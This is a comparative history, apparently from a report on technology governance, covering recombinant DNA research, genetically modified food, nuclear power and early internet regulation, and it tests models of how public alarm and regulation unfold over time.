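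Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places held similar debates. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after biologists lobbied him hard, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

By March 1977, people in Washington took a federal law on recombinant DNA research for granted and were arguing only about its contents, Cook-Deegan recalls in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills in all. Many scientists also wanted a federal law, because a single national standard would stop each town from writing its own. They changed their minds when they read Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, with power to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The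 Scientists' Faustian Bargain* puts the fines at up to $10,000 per violation per day.

In August 1977, Fields described in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* how Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist, had helped unite more than two dozen scientific societies behind a set of principles for any law. The societies wanted authority to stay with the health department and with local committees that included plenty of researchers. Halvorson complained that the Senate bill gave lay people too much power. Several scientists who had first raised the alarm joined the effort, as Walter Sullivan of The New York Times noted with some irony. The Kennedy bill and the main House bill both got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Some members of Congress wanted penalties, some trusted scientists and others preferred to leave the matter to towns, and the case for urgency was weakening by the month.

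Meanwhile, self-regulation had failed in a minor case that Congress did not yet know about. Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich and colleagues in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They learned of the breach on 1 March, destroyed the bacteria, and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. Their laboratory chiefs announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

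### Why concern fell

NIH barely relaxed its rules until December 1978, and then did so quickly. The revised guidelines issued that month eased many requirements and included a procedure for further changes. At the same time the health department added fourteen members to the NIH advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for much of the work with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. Baltimore and a colleague had by then proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee refused and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

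The change had a good scientific basis. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic strain. NIH scientists then tested whether such bacteria could cause disease. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus, and the scientists published the results in 1979. Hundreds of laboratories had also been doing recombinant DNA work for years without an outbreak.

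Evidence alone doesn't explain the timing, though. Anderson and a colleague had presented results at Asilomar that already suggested K-12 was a poor vehicle for spreading genes, and the working group on plasmids had made similar calculations. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them. By 1977 scientists had a strong reason to publicise such findings, because Kennedy's bill was in the Senate. Once the public outcry had begun, Berg did not want to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

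Money also mattered. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* complained that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street while Stanford and the University of California applied for patents. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that inventors could patent engineered organisms, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. Legislators who had feared an epidemic in 1976 could now see the technology's commercial potential. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since estimates of the risk were falling over the same years. The commercial motive would be more suspicious if the relaxed rules had led to harm, but the National Library of Medicine's history reports no new epidemic pathogen in three decades of research.

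### What Asilomar left out

On the third day of the conference, participants received a critical open letter from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists that included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The group wrote that such decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited experts to talk about safety, so they left aside biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and who would own the results. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's lasting legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not any particular rule. People now cite the meeting as a model for AI and other fields.

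Berg and Singer later defended the narrow agenda on practical grounds, saying that three and a half days were barely enough to settle safety. Fredrickson adds that historians should judge the meeting by what its participants knew in 1975. A better reply is that the scientists did not keep the decision to themselves. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* treats their self-policing as a small part of a process that also included city councils and months of public argument. This reply is persuasive on safety but not on the subjects left off the agenda, which the councils mostly didn't take up either.

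Weapons are the clearest case. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological warfare because it considered the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention sufficient. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, was by then running a large secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

### The same technique in food

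In the 1970s, European governments dealt with laboratory research on recombinant DNA more quietly than the United States did. Britain began requiring laboratories to notify the authorities of such work in 1978, after far less public argument than in the United States. Two decades later, the public argument was greater in Europe.

In 1986, American agencies decided to regulate genetically engineered products under existing laws, based on what the product was rather than how it was made. The European Community instead passed directives in 1990 specifically on genetically modified organisms, requiring companies to get approval for each one they wanted to release or sell. These directives came years before genetically modified products reached European shops.

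The first genetically modified food in British supermarkets caused no trouble. From 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a paste made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary paste, and shoppers bought some 1.8 million tins. Public opinion turned against modified food over soya. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn American soya beans began to arrive with a modified variety mixed in, and European consumers could not tell which products contained it. Environmental groups campaigned against the shipments. In early 1999 a dispute over whether modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats filled British newspapers, and the supermarkets withdrew their modified products, including the tomato paste.

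The European Union approved no new genetically modified products after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until there were rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients. Under the voting rules a minority of that size could stall approvals, so the halt needed no law and no majority. Protest was one of several causes. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn under the new rules. Most European farmers still don't grow modified crops, though the livestock industry imports large quantities of modified soya for feed.

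American farmers planted modified varieties on 17 per cent of their soya acreage in 1997, 54 per cent in 2000 and over 90 per cent by 2007, according to the Department of Agriculture. Americans also had a scare in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. The next year the modified share of soya acreage rose to 68 per cent.

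Americans and Europeans reacted in opposite ways to nearly the same seeds, so the technique itself can't explain the difference. The timing of BSE and differences in institutions explain part of it. Five governments could stop approvals in Europe, while opponents in the United States would have had to persuade Congress or the agencies to act. Reactions also depended on who benefited. Europeans never turned against insulin from engineered bacteria, and in the European Commission's surveys of the 1990s they supported medical uses of genetic engineering much more than food uses. Diabetics could see how the technique helped them, whereas herbicide-tolerant soya helped farmers and the company that sold the herbicide but not shoppers.

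### The anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists, and put weapons on the agenda along with AI and the release of organisms into the environment. The participants produced separate appeals instead of a single agreed statement, which is roughly the drawback that Berg's defenders would have predicted from a wider agenda.

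They also discussed a new warning about mirror bacteria. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought the ability to build one was at least ten years off. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence of safety appears.

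This goes further than the 1974 letter, whose signatories wanted to resume work once they understood the risks. Restraint is also easier in this case. The 1974 pause stopped experiments that laboratories were ready to do that month, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria would stop little work today, and many useful mirror molecules can be made without a living cell. Restraint will be harder if mirror bacteria become nearly achievable and someone expects to profit from them.

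### Order, timing and ending

| Date | Laboratory research, United States | Food and crops, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1973 | 1996 |
| First organised warning | 1973 | 1980s |
| Peak of opposition or attention | 1976 to 1977 | About 1999 |
| First binding rule | 1976 | 1986, in Denmark |
| First national statute on the main hazard | None | 1986 in Denmark, 1990 across the Community |
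| Settlement or reversal | 1982 | 2004, though national opt-outs followed in 2015 |

If the NIH guidelines count as a binding national rule, the regulatory lag for laboratory research is about three years, compared with seventy for the American car. The guidelines applied only to laboratories that received federal money, and no statute ever covered the rest. For genetically modified food in Europe, the lag is negative because the rules came before the products.

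Neither the laboratory case nor the crop case followed the order in the warning-shot sequence, because binding rules came before any serious harm. In the laboratory case, the pause and the guidelines also came before public alarm peaked, so the alarm cannot have caused them. The tech panic cycle fits that case better, since fear peaked and then fell as use spread. But Grady and Castro blame panics on people who gain from them, and this one started with the inventors, who had the most to lose. In Europe, rules came first, followed by a period of calm sales and then alarm. Adoption of modified soya in the United States rose without collapsing, which does not support the hype cycle.

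Alarm over laboratory research peaked about three years after the first warning, and the rules were settled after nine. The main European dispute over the same technique, which concerned food, came some twenty years after the American one, and the United States had no halt comparable to Europe's. A forecaster who concluded in 1982 that the controversy was over would have been right about laboratories but badly wrong about European food.

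The laboratory case fits the tech panic cycle well, because the fear proved exaggerated. Containment can't fully explain why the feared epidemic never came, since NIH exempted most of the work from its rules in 1981. The European case went differently. Most European governments chose in 2015 to keep genetically modified crops out of their fields, and a US National Academies review the next year found no sign that modified foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Downs's model correctly predicts that the institutions survive in both cases, but it also predicts that the problem survives, and in the laboratory it mostly didn't.

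## Nuclear power, 1946 to the present

Congress passed a law on nuclear energy before there was a nuclear power industry, whereas scientists and officials wrote rules for recombinant DNA about three years after the first experiments. When President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, nobody had yet made electricity with a reactor. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

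### Control, then promotion

The main hazard to score is a release of radioactive material from a damaged reactor. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after two bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act dealt chiefly with secrecy and the control of weapons, though it also let the Atomic Energy Commission set safety standards for nuclear materials. A 1954 law covered power stations, allowing companies to own reactors under licence and making the commission responsible for public safety. The first full-scale American station opened at Shippingport, near Pittsburgh, in December 1957, so the regulatory lag is minus three years.

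The commission also had to promote the industry it licensed, and it kept both jobs until Congress split it up in 1974. President Eisenhower launched the international "Atoms for Peace" campaign in December 1953, and in August 1955 some 1,500 nuclear experts met in Geneva to discuss civilian uses. Kirchhof (2020), in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, describes widespread trust in technological progress among politicians, officials, experts and journalists in Austria, Denmark, West Germany, Italy and Sweden. In one drawing, the campaign promised 400 trips round the earth on a single gram of fuel.

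Power companies were less keen. Kirchhof notes that many European suppliers backed nuclear power only if the state took the financial risk. American utilities had the same worry. In 1957, before Shippingport opened, the commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress then capped liability for an accident at $560 million and promised public money for most of that amount.

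Organised opposition began at about the same time. In 1956 the United Auto Workers and other unions challenged the permit for the Fermi reactor, about thirty miles from Detroit, on safety grounds. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone. In California, residents fought a plant beside an earthquake fault at Bodega Bay until the utility gave up in 1964. These were local disputes, and for most of the 1960s nuclear power was not a national issue.

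### Orders collapsed before the public turned

The American boom began in December 1963, when a New Jersey utility bought the Oyster Creek plant from General Electric at a fixed price that seemed to make nuclear power cheaper than coal. Utilities ordered about 80 reactors in the second half of the 1960s and more than 140 in the first half of the 1970s. Orders then stopped suddenly, according to the Energy Information Administration's count.

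| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, utilities had cancelled 53 reactors and almost stopped buying new ones. They later cancelled every order they had placed between 1974 and 1978. The immediate cause was the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that demand for electricity would keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, but in 1974 it hardly grew at all. Interest rates were also rising, which hurt nuclear plants more than others because most of their cost comes before they sell any power.

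Public opinion was still favourable. In July 1977, 69 per cent of Americans polled by CBS News and The New York Times approved of building more nuclear plants. The previous year, voters in California and six other states had rejected ballot measures to restrict them, all by wide margins. But in Harris polls, opposition to new plants rose from about a fifth of the public in 1975 to about three in ten in 1978. California's legislature also banned new plants in 1976 until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste.

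In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, the German political scientist Felix Kolb accepts that American utilities abandoned nuclear plants mainly for economic reasons, but argues that opponents helped create those reasons by delaying construction and pressing for stricter standards. His argument is plausible for the cancellations of the late 1970s, but less convincing for the fall from 42 plant orders to 4 in two years, because the fall came so soon after the oil crisis.

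The industry's troubles may even have led to the protests. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) traces the American movement to the early 1970s, when changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry. Its supporters and political leaders publicly defended it, which gave opponents a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. Pollak similarly argues that the movement in Western Europe formed in response to governments greatly expanding their nuclear plans after oil prices rose in 1973. In both accounts people mobilised against a policy, which would explain why there had been so little protest during nearly two decades of living with the technology.

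The movement against nuclear power certainly began before any famous accident. In April 1976 the sociologist Helga Nowotny was already trying to explain it to the nuclear scientists it had surprised. In *Social Aspects of the Nuclear Power Controversy*, Nowotny (1976) distinguished disputes over particular sites from a more permanent movement and described how each strengthened the other. She also thought that public opposition depended partly on open disagreement among experts.

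### Three accidents

CBS News has put much the same question to Americans at long intervals since 1977.

| Date of poll | Approved of building more nuclear plants |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69 per cent |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46 per cent |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34 per cent |
| 2008 | 57 per cent |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43 per cent |

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, about half of a reactor core melted but very little radiation escaped. Public approval of nuclear power fell by 23 points between the polls taken before and after the accident. That is an upper limit on the accident's effect, since nearly two years separated the polls and opposition was already growing. Support recovered a little within months, but by the early 1980s more Americans opposed new plants than favoured them.

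American opinion of nuclear power was already negative when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. CBS polls did not find a clear majority in favour again for roughly two decades. The effects on policy were brief in some countries and long in others. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all its reactors. In 1988 Sweden's parliament scheduled the first two reactor closures for 1995 and 1996, but it dropped those dates in 1991. Dutch opinion had been slowly warming to nuclear power since 1978, but Chernobyl reversed the trend, according to Kolb's figures.

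After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, American support for nuclear power fell only briefly. Gallup found 57 per cent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy as a source of electricity a few days before the accident and 57 per cent a year later. Support then fell to 44 per cent by 2016 with no new accident, which Gallup attributed to cheap fuel making energy seem less urgent. In Japan the effect lasted about twelve years. The Asahi newspaper did not find a majority for restarting the country's reactors until February 2023, when 51 per cent were in favour. France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country, had no sustained rise in opposition.

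Accidents can therefore move opinion a long way, but the size and duration of the effect vary too much to give a forecaster a rule. They also have effects that polls miss. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger, notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima years later. The accident may have changed minds or given existing opponents a better example, and the summary leaves open how much each contributes.

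Germany's response to Fukushima suggests that an accident affects policy most where politicians are already divided. By 2002, a government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in the autumn of 2010, over strong opposition, then reversed the decision within days of the accident and closed eight of the seventeen reactors in 2011. Britain, where the main parties supported new plants, continued planning them.

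### Why countries diverged

The most useful evidence against a fixed sequence comes from comparing countries that had the same technology at the same time. In a 1988 article, the American sociologist James Jasper described a "political life cycle" of technological controversies, and Kolb cites the article among the studies showing that protest came before heavy news coverage. Jasper's later book, *Nuclear Politics* (1990), makes such a cycle look less helpful for prediction. It compares the United States, Sweden and France, using a hundred interviews with managers, policymakers and activists. The three countries had very similar policies at the time of the oil crisis. Afterwards, France built more reactors than it needed, the United States cancelled most of its orders, and Sweden finished its planned plants while promising to close them all by 2010.

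Jasper attributes much of the difference between the countries to the choices of a few people. In the years just after the crisis, American decisions came to depend on cost, Swedish ones on party politics, and French ones on senior officials' enthusiasm for the technology. Jasper argues that from about 1976, structures became more rigid and each country lost its room to change course. Three cases can't prove this, and interviewees tend to remember their own choices as important. But the explanation does show how countries that started in the same place could end so far apart, which is difficult to explain by lasting institutions alone.

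Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) offered that kind of account, comparing anti-nuclear movements in the same three countries and West Germany. According to Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997), Kitschelt classified states in two ways. A state is open if outsiders can easily influence decisions, for instance through many parties or an independent legislature, and otherwise closed. It is strong if the government can carry out its decisions, and weak if courts, regions or private companies can obstruct them.

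| State | Type | Expected tactics | Expected change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open, strong | Working through official channels | Much |
| United States | Open, weak | Working through official channels | Little |
| France | Closed, strong | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | Closed, weak | Confrontation | Little |

Kitschelt also questioned a rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when they have no strong oil companies at home. This seems to fit France and the United States, but he pointed out that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and both retreated from nuclear power.

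*Resources' The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* broadly supports Kitschelt's view that institutions matter, since opponents in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden used official channels to delay nuclear expansion. Kitschelt's critics also accept that institutions matter, but Honda's main objection is that a country's institutions barely change from year to year, so they cannot explain why a movement rises, falls or changes tactics.

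Kolb tested these ideas on eighteen rich democracies before Chernobyl. For each country he calculated what share of the reactors planned by government or industry never ran or had to close. It was 100 per cent in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, 60 in the Netherlands, 40 in the United States, 34 in West Germany and under 8 in Sweden. It was zero in Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and Japan. He then correlated this share with eight possible causes, using a rank correlation that runs from minus one to one.

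Divisions among political leaders had the strongest link with opponents' success, at 0.63. Opponents also did better where they were trying to prevent a country's first plant, where the population was small and where public opinion was hostile, with links of between 0.57 and 0.60 in absolute value. All four links were statistically significant, but the link with the strength of the protest movement, at 0.34, was not. France had one of the strongest movements in the sample and stopped nothing, while the modest Dutch movement stopped most of the programme. When Kolb removed the four countries where opponents were trying to prevent a first plant, population was no longer significant but the openness of institutions was, which partly supports Kitschelt's argument.

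Kolb's comparison of West Germany and France shows how this worked. In late 1976 the authorities issued a permit for a plant at Brokdorf, in northern Germany, and announced it only after the builders had moved equipment in overnight behind police lines. Two weeks later ten thousand people demonstrated there, and some broke through the barriers. Regional branches of both governing parties began adopting anti-nuclear positions. In 1977 courts suspended work at several sites, and one asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. In France, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched against a reactor at Malville in July 1977, and the march ended in violence. But French parties were not seriously divided, French judges had no atomic energy law to interpret, and the programme went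 ahead.

Kolb's measure counts reactors that utilities dropped because demand had fallen as reactors that opponents prevented. This serious weakness probably inflates the American figure. His scores for political division also rest on his own reading of case studies, and parties may split because a movement is winning. Sweden doesn't fit at all, since it has the top score for division and Kitschelt expected much change there, yet nearly the whole programme went ahead. The 1980 referendum, in which about 40 per cent voted for a rapid phase-out, led to a distant closing date and let construction continue.

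Even so, two results seem fairly safe. The first is that neither critical opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a separate comparison using polls and protest data, also concludes this. The second is that several of the countries that gave up nuclear power did so before any famous accident. Denmark's prime minister shelved the country's first plant in August 1976 after seeing the polls, and Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent in November 1978 against opening a completed plant.

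### Why American plants became expensive

Cost was another obstacle to expanding nuclear power in the United States after 1979. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. People disagree about whether safety regulation was the main cause. If it was, public fear may have stopped this expansion indirectly, by leading to rules that made nuclear power uncompetitive.

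AI Impacts makes the strongest version of this claim. Drawing on Heninger's study of nuclear power, it estimates that American safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. It argues that most technologies get cheaper by a fairly constant fraction each time total output doubles, and that nuclear plants did too until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise costs. On this account, utilities then built fewer plants and engineers had less chance to experiment with small designs, so the industry stopped learning how to build cheaply. AI Impacts adds that regulators have little reason to correct this, because people blame them for accidents but give them little credit for plants that work. The summary's author concedes that it is written more confidently than they believe.

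There is good evidence that regulation raised costs. According to Kolb, the analyst Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that stricter standards had doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering effort. Kolb also cites a German estimate from the same year that, without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs instead of 14.7.

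The tenfold figure is much harder to defend. AI Impacts takes its account of learning from a 2017 paper by Peter Lang, who estimated that nuclear power could have cost about a tenth as much had its early trend continued. That estimate extrapolates over half a century from misleading early prices. To win customers, General Electric and Westinghouse sold the first commercial plants at fixed prices well below what they cost to build, and lost close to a billion dollars on them. Even reactors begun in 1966 and 1967, before most of the new rules, cost about twice their estimates.

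A 2020 MIT study led by Jessika Trancik found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, and workers on recent projects were far less productive than the industry had expected. Costs rose much less in France, where a single state-owned utility built standard designs and rarely lost in court. South Korea reports falling costs, which suggests that building the same design repeatedly helps, but outsiders have had trouble checking its figures.

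Regulation probably accounts for a substantial part of the increase, along with unrealistic early prices, poor project management and the interest that utilities paid during delays. It's less clear that public alarm caused the regulation. AI Impacts attributes the rules largely to public outcry, but regulators were tightening them in the early 1970s, when most Americans still wanted more plants. Lawsuits had more influence at that stage, and a small organised group with a good legal case could change the rules without public support. In 1971 a federal court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the Atomic Energy Commission to review environmental effects properly, which delayed licences across the country.

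### The revival of the 2020s

Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. That month a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong and 34 per cent thought it was right. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut off much of the country's gas a year earlier, but the government kept the reactors open for only an extra three and a half months. The closure followed a 2011 decision that reflected public opinion at the time, and the utilities had planned their staff, fuel and maintenance around it.

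Other countries moved the opposite way:

- **Belgium** repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, after 22 years.
- **Sweden** changed its law to allow more reactors on more sites, and in 2025 approved state loans for building them.
- **Italy's** cabinet adopted a bill in 2025 to permit nuclear power again, despite referendums against it in 1987 and 2011.
- **Denmark** announced in 2025 that it would study modern reactors, forty years after its parliament ruled out nuclear power.
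- **Japan** dropped the goal of reducing its dependence on nuclear power in its energy plan of February 2025. It had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024.

The change isn't universal. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the measure to pass.

American opinion has recovered to about where it stood before Fukushima. Gallup found 61 per cent in favour of nuclear energy in 2025, one point below the record high of 2010. The share of Americans who want more nuclear plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Climate change, gas prices and demand from technology companies all played a part. These companies want power for their data centres at all hours and can afford to pay extra for it. Data centres used about 4.4 per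 cent of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028.

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 because it was losing money and now plans to reopen under a new name. Google made a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in October 2025. Two months earlier, regulators had cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operating status. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to aim to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and told regulators to decide on new licences within eighteen months.

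So far, however, Americans have changed their minds mainly about old reactors. The two newest large reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. By the end of 2025 no American company had started building another. Firm orders would be a better sign than polls that the boom of the early 1970s was returning, since approval was also high in 1977, when utilities had almost stopped buying reactors.

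It's hard to find a settled stage in this history. In 1995 the United States appeared to have finished with new reactors, Italy to have abandoned nuclear power, and France to be committed to it. Italy has since tried twice to return. France passed a law in 2015 to cut the nuclear share of its electricity to half, then abandoned the target and planned new reactors. Kirchhof chose her five countries because all had moved from optimistic interest in nuclear power to a national decision to phase it out. By the end of 2025 only Austria's position looked entirely secure.

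Safety rules for nuclear power have been more stable than decisions about whether to build reactors, which suggests that a country can settle how to control a technology while still disagreeing about whether to use it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is still the basis for licensing American reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which some people now propose as a model for governing AI, has inspected nuclear materials since the early 1960s.

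### Order, timing and ending

| Date | Nuclear power in the United States |
|---|---|
| First public use | 1957 |
| First organised warning | 1956 |
| Peak of opposition or attention | 1979 for protests, 1986 for polls |
| First binding rule | 1946 |
| First national statute on the main hazard | 1954 |
| Settlement or reversal | No lasting settlement on building; reversal under way since about 2022 |

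The warning-shot sequence gets the order of events wrong, because binding rules came before any serious reactor accident. Hiroshima does explain the law of 1946, but it is a poor example of a warning shot because it was a deliberate act of war and the law was mainly about weapons. Accidents did lead to stricter rules later. Japan, for example, created an independent regulator after Fukushima. The tech panic cycle also fails, since opposition in the United States grew while the number of working reactors there rose from under 60 in 1975 to about 100 in 1986.

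The hype cycle fits nuclear power better than it fits the car. American reactor orders peaked in 1973 and then collapsed, but nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from under 5 per cent to about 20 per cent by 1990 as utilities finished the plants they had already ordered. But France's reactors came into wide use without a comparable collapse first.

By Gartner's figures, a technology takes between two and eight years to pass through the whole hype cycle, but American reactor orders have been in the trough for about fifty. Opposition became a national issue in West Germany in 1976. In the same year, opposition in Denmark was strong enough to stop a nuclear programme, but in Britain and Canada it never stopped one. The effects of accidents on public opinion lasted from less than a year to about two decades.

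Under the tech panic cycle, the fears should prove exaggerated in the end, and for most countries they largely did. No one died of radiation at Three Mile Island, and Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, though the evacuation contributed to more than two thousand deaths. Chernobyl, however, killed about thirty people within months, and a United Nations group estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of those most exposed would eventually die of cancer. The hazard that opponents warned of was real, although coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity.

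Downs's cycle describes the United States in the 1990s fairly well. Public attention had moved elsewhere, the regulator was still in place, and the country had no permanent place for its nuclear waste. It still has none, so that part of the prediction holds. The model allows for revivals of attention, but Downs had in mind renewed worry about an unsolved problem, whereas people returned to nuclear power in the 2020s because they wanted the electricity.

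## The internet, 1993 to the present

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the American military started in 1969. Few people outside universities and government used it before 1993, when the first popular graphical web browser, Mosaic, came out. By 1996 about 40 million people were online, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

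People have blamed the internet for harms as different as fraud and election meddling, whereas a nuclear reactor has one main hazard. This section scores the complaint that the internet harms children, because that is the one that led legislators to act in both the 1990s and the 2020s. It scores the complaint twice because the feared cause changed from pornography to social media.

### The cyberporn scare and the law of 1996

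Time magazine's cover story of 3 July 1995, on "cyberporn", was about a paper by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Ethical Spectacle's *The Barnum of Cyberporn*, the paper's best-known finding was that 83.5 per cent of the images on Usenet, a large set of public discussion boards, were pornographic. But Rimm had looked only at boards where people posted image files. Time reported in the same article that pornographic images made up about 3 per cent of Usenet messages, and that Usenet carried 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about a third of one per cent.

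Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, compared Rimm's study of online pornography to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble, according to the R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*. Godwin also noticed that Rimm reported a trend while claiming his study was the first of its kind. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* adds that Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had raised serious doubts about the study before publication and that Time left them out.

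In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), Elmer-DeWitt called his 1995 *Time* cover story on online pornography by far the worst of his 35-year career. He had sensed a problem while writing it but didn't raise it because he was afraid of losing the cover. This supports Grady and Castro's claim that journalists' incentives feed panics.

Senator Charles Grassley entered the paper into the Congressional Record, and Senator James Exon quoted its figures on the Senate floor. The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for Exon's ban on online indecency in mid-June, before the cover story appeared. President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that led the challenge to the act, anyone who put "indecent" or "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it risked two years in jail and a $250,000 fine.

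On 26 June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down both provisions. The justices accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim, but held that the Act suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. They expected software that let parents block indecent material to be widely available soon, and noted that Congress had not held hearings on the Act's particular problems. The government had argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet, but the Court found this unpersuasive because the internet was growing so fast. It left in place the ban on sending minors obscene material, which the Constitution does not protect.

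Another part of the Act, Section 230, survived because nobody had challenged it. Its legislative history includes the 1995 case of Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024). A New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's libel because it removed some posts and so acted as a publisher. The ruling made it safer for a service to remove nothing, and Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to end that incentive. The section bars courts from treating a site as the publisher of what its users post, and it lets a site remove material in good faith without losing that protection.

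Kenneth Zeran brought the first important test of Section 230. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that mocked the victims, and listed Zeran's telephone number. Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly after he complained, and lost in 1997. The judges read Section 230 as protecting a site even when it knows about a harmful post. WYSU (2021) reported that some experts blame that reading for the spread of harassment and disinformation, while Lim (2026), in *Law that built the internet turns 30*, credits the section with letting platforms grow without the constant threat of lawsuits. The law may well have had both effects.

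### Hands off, 1997 to 2016

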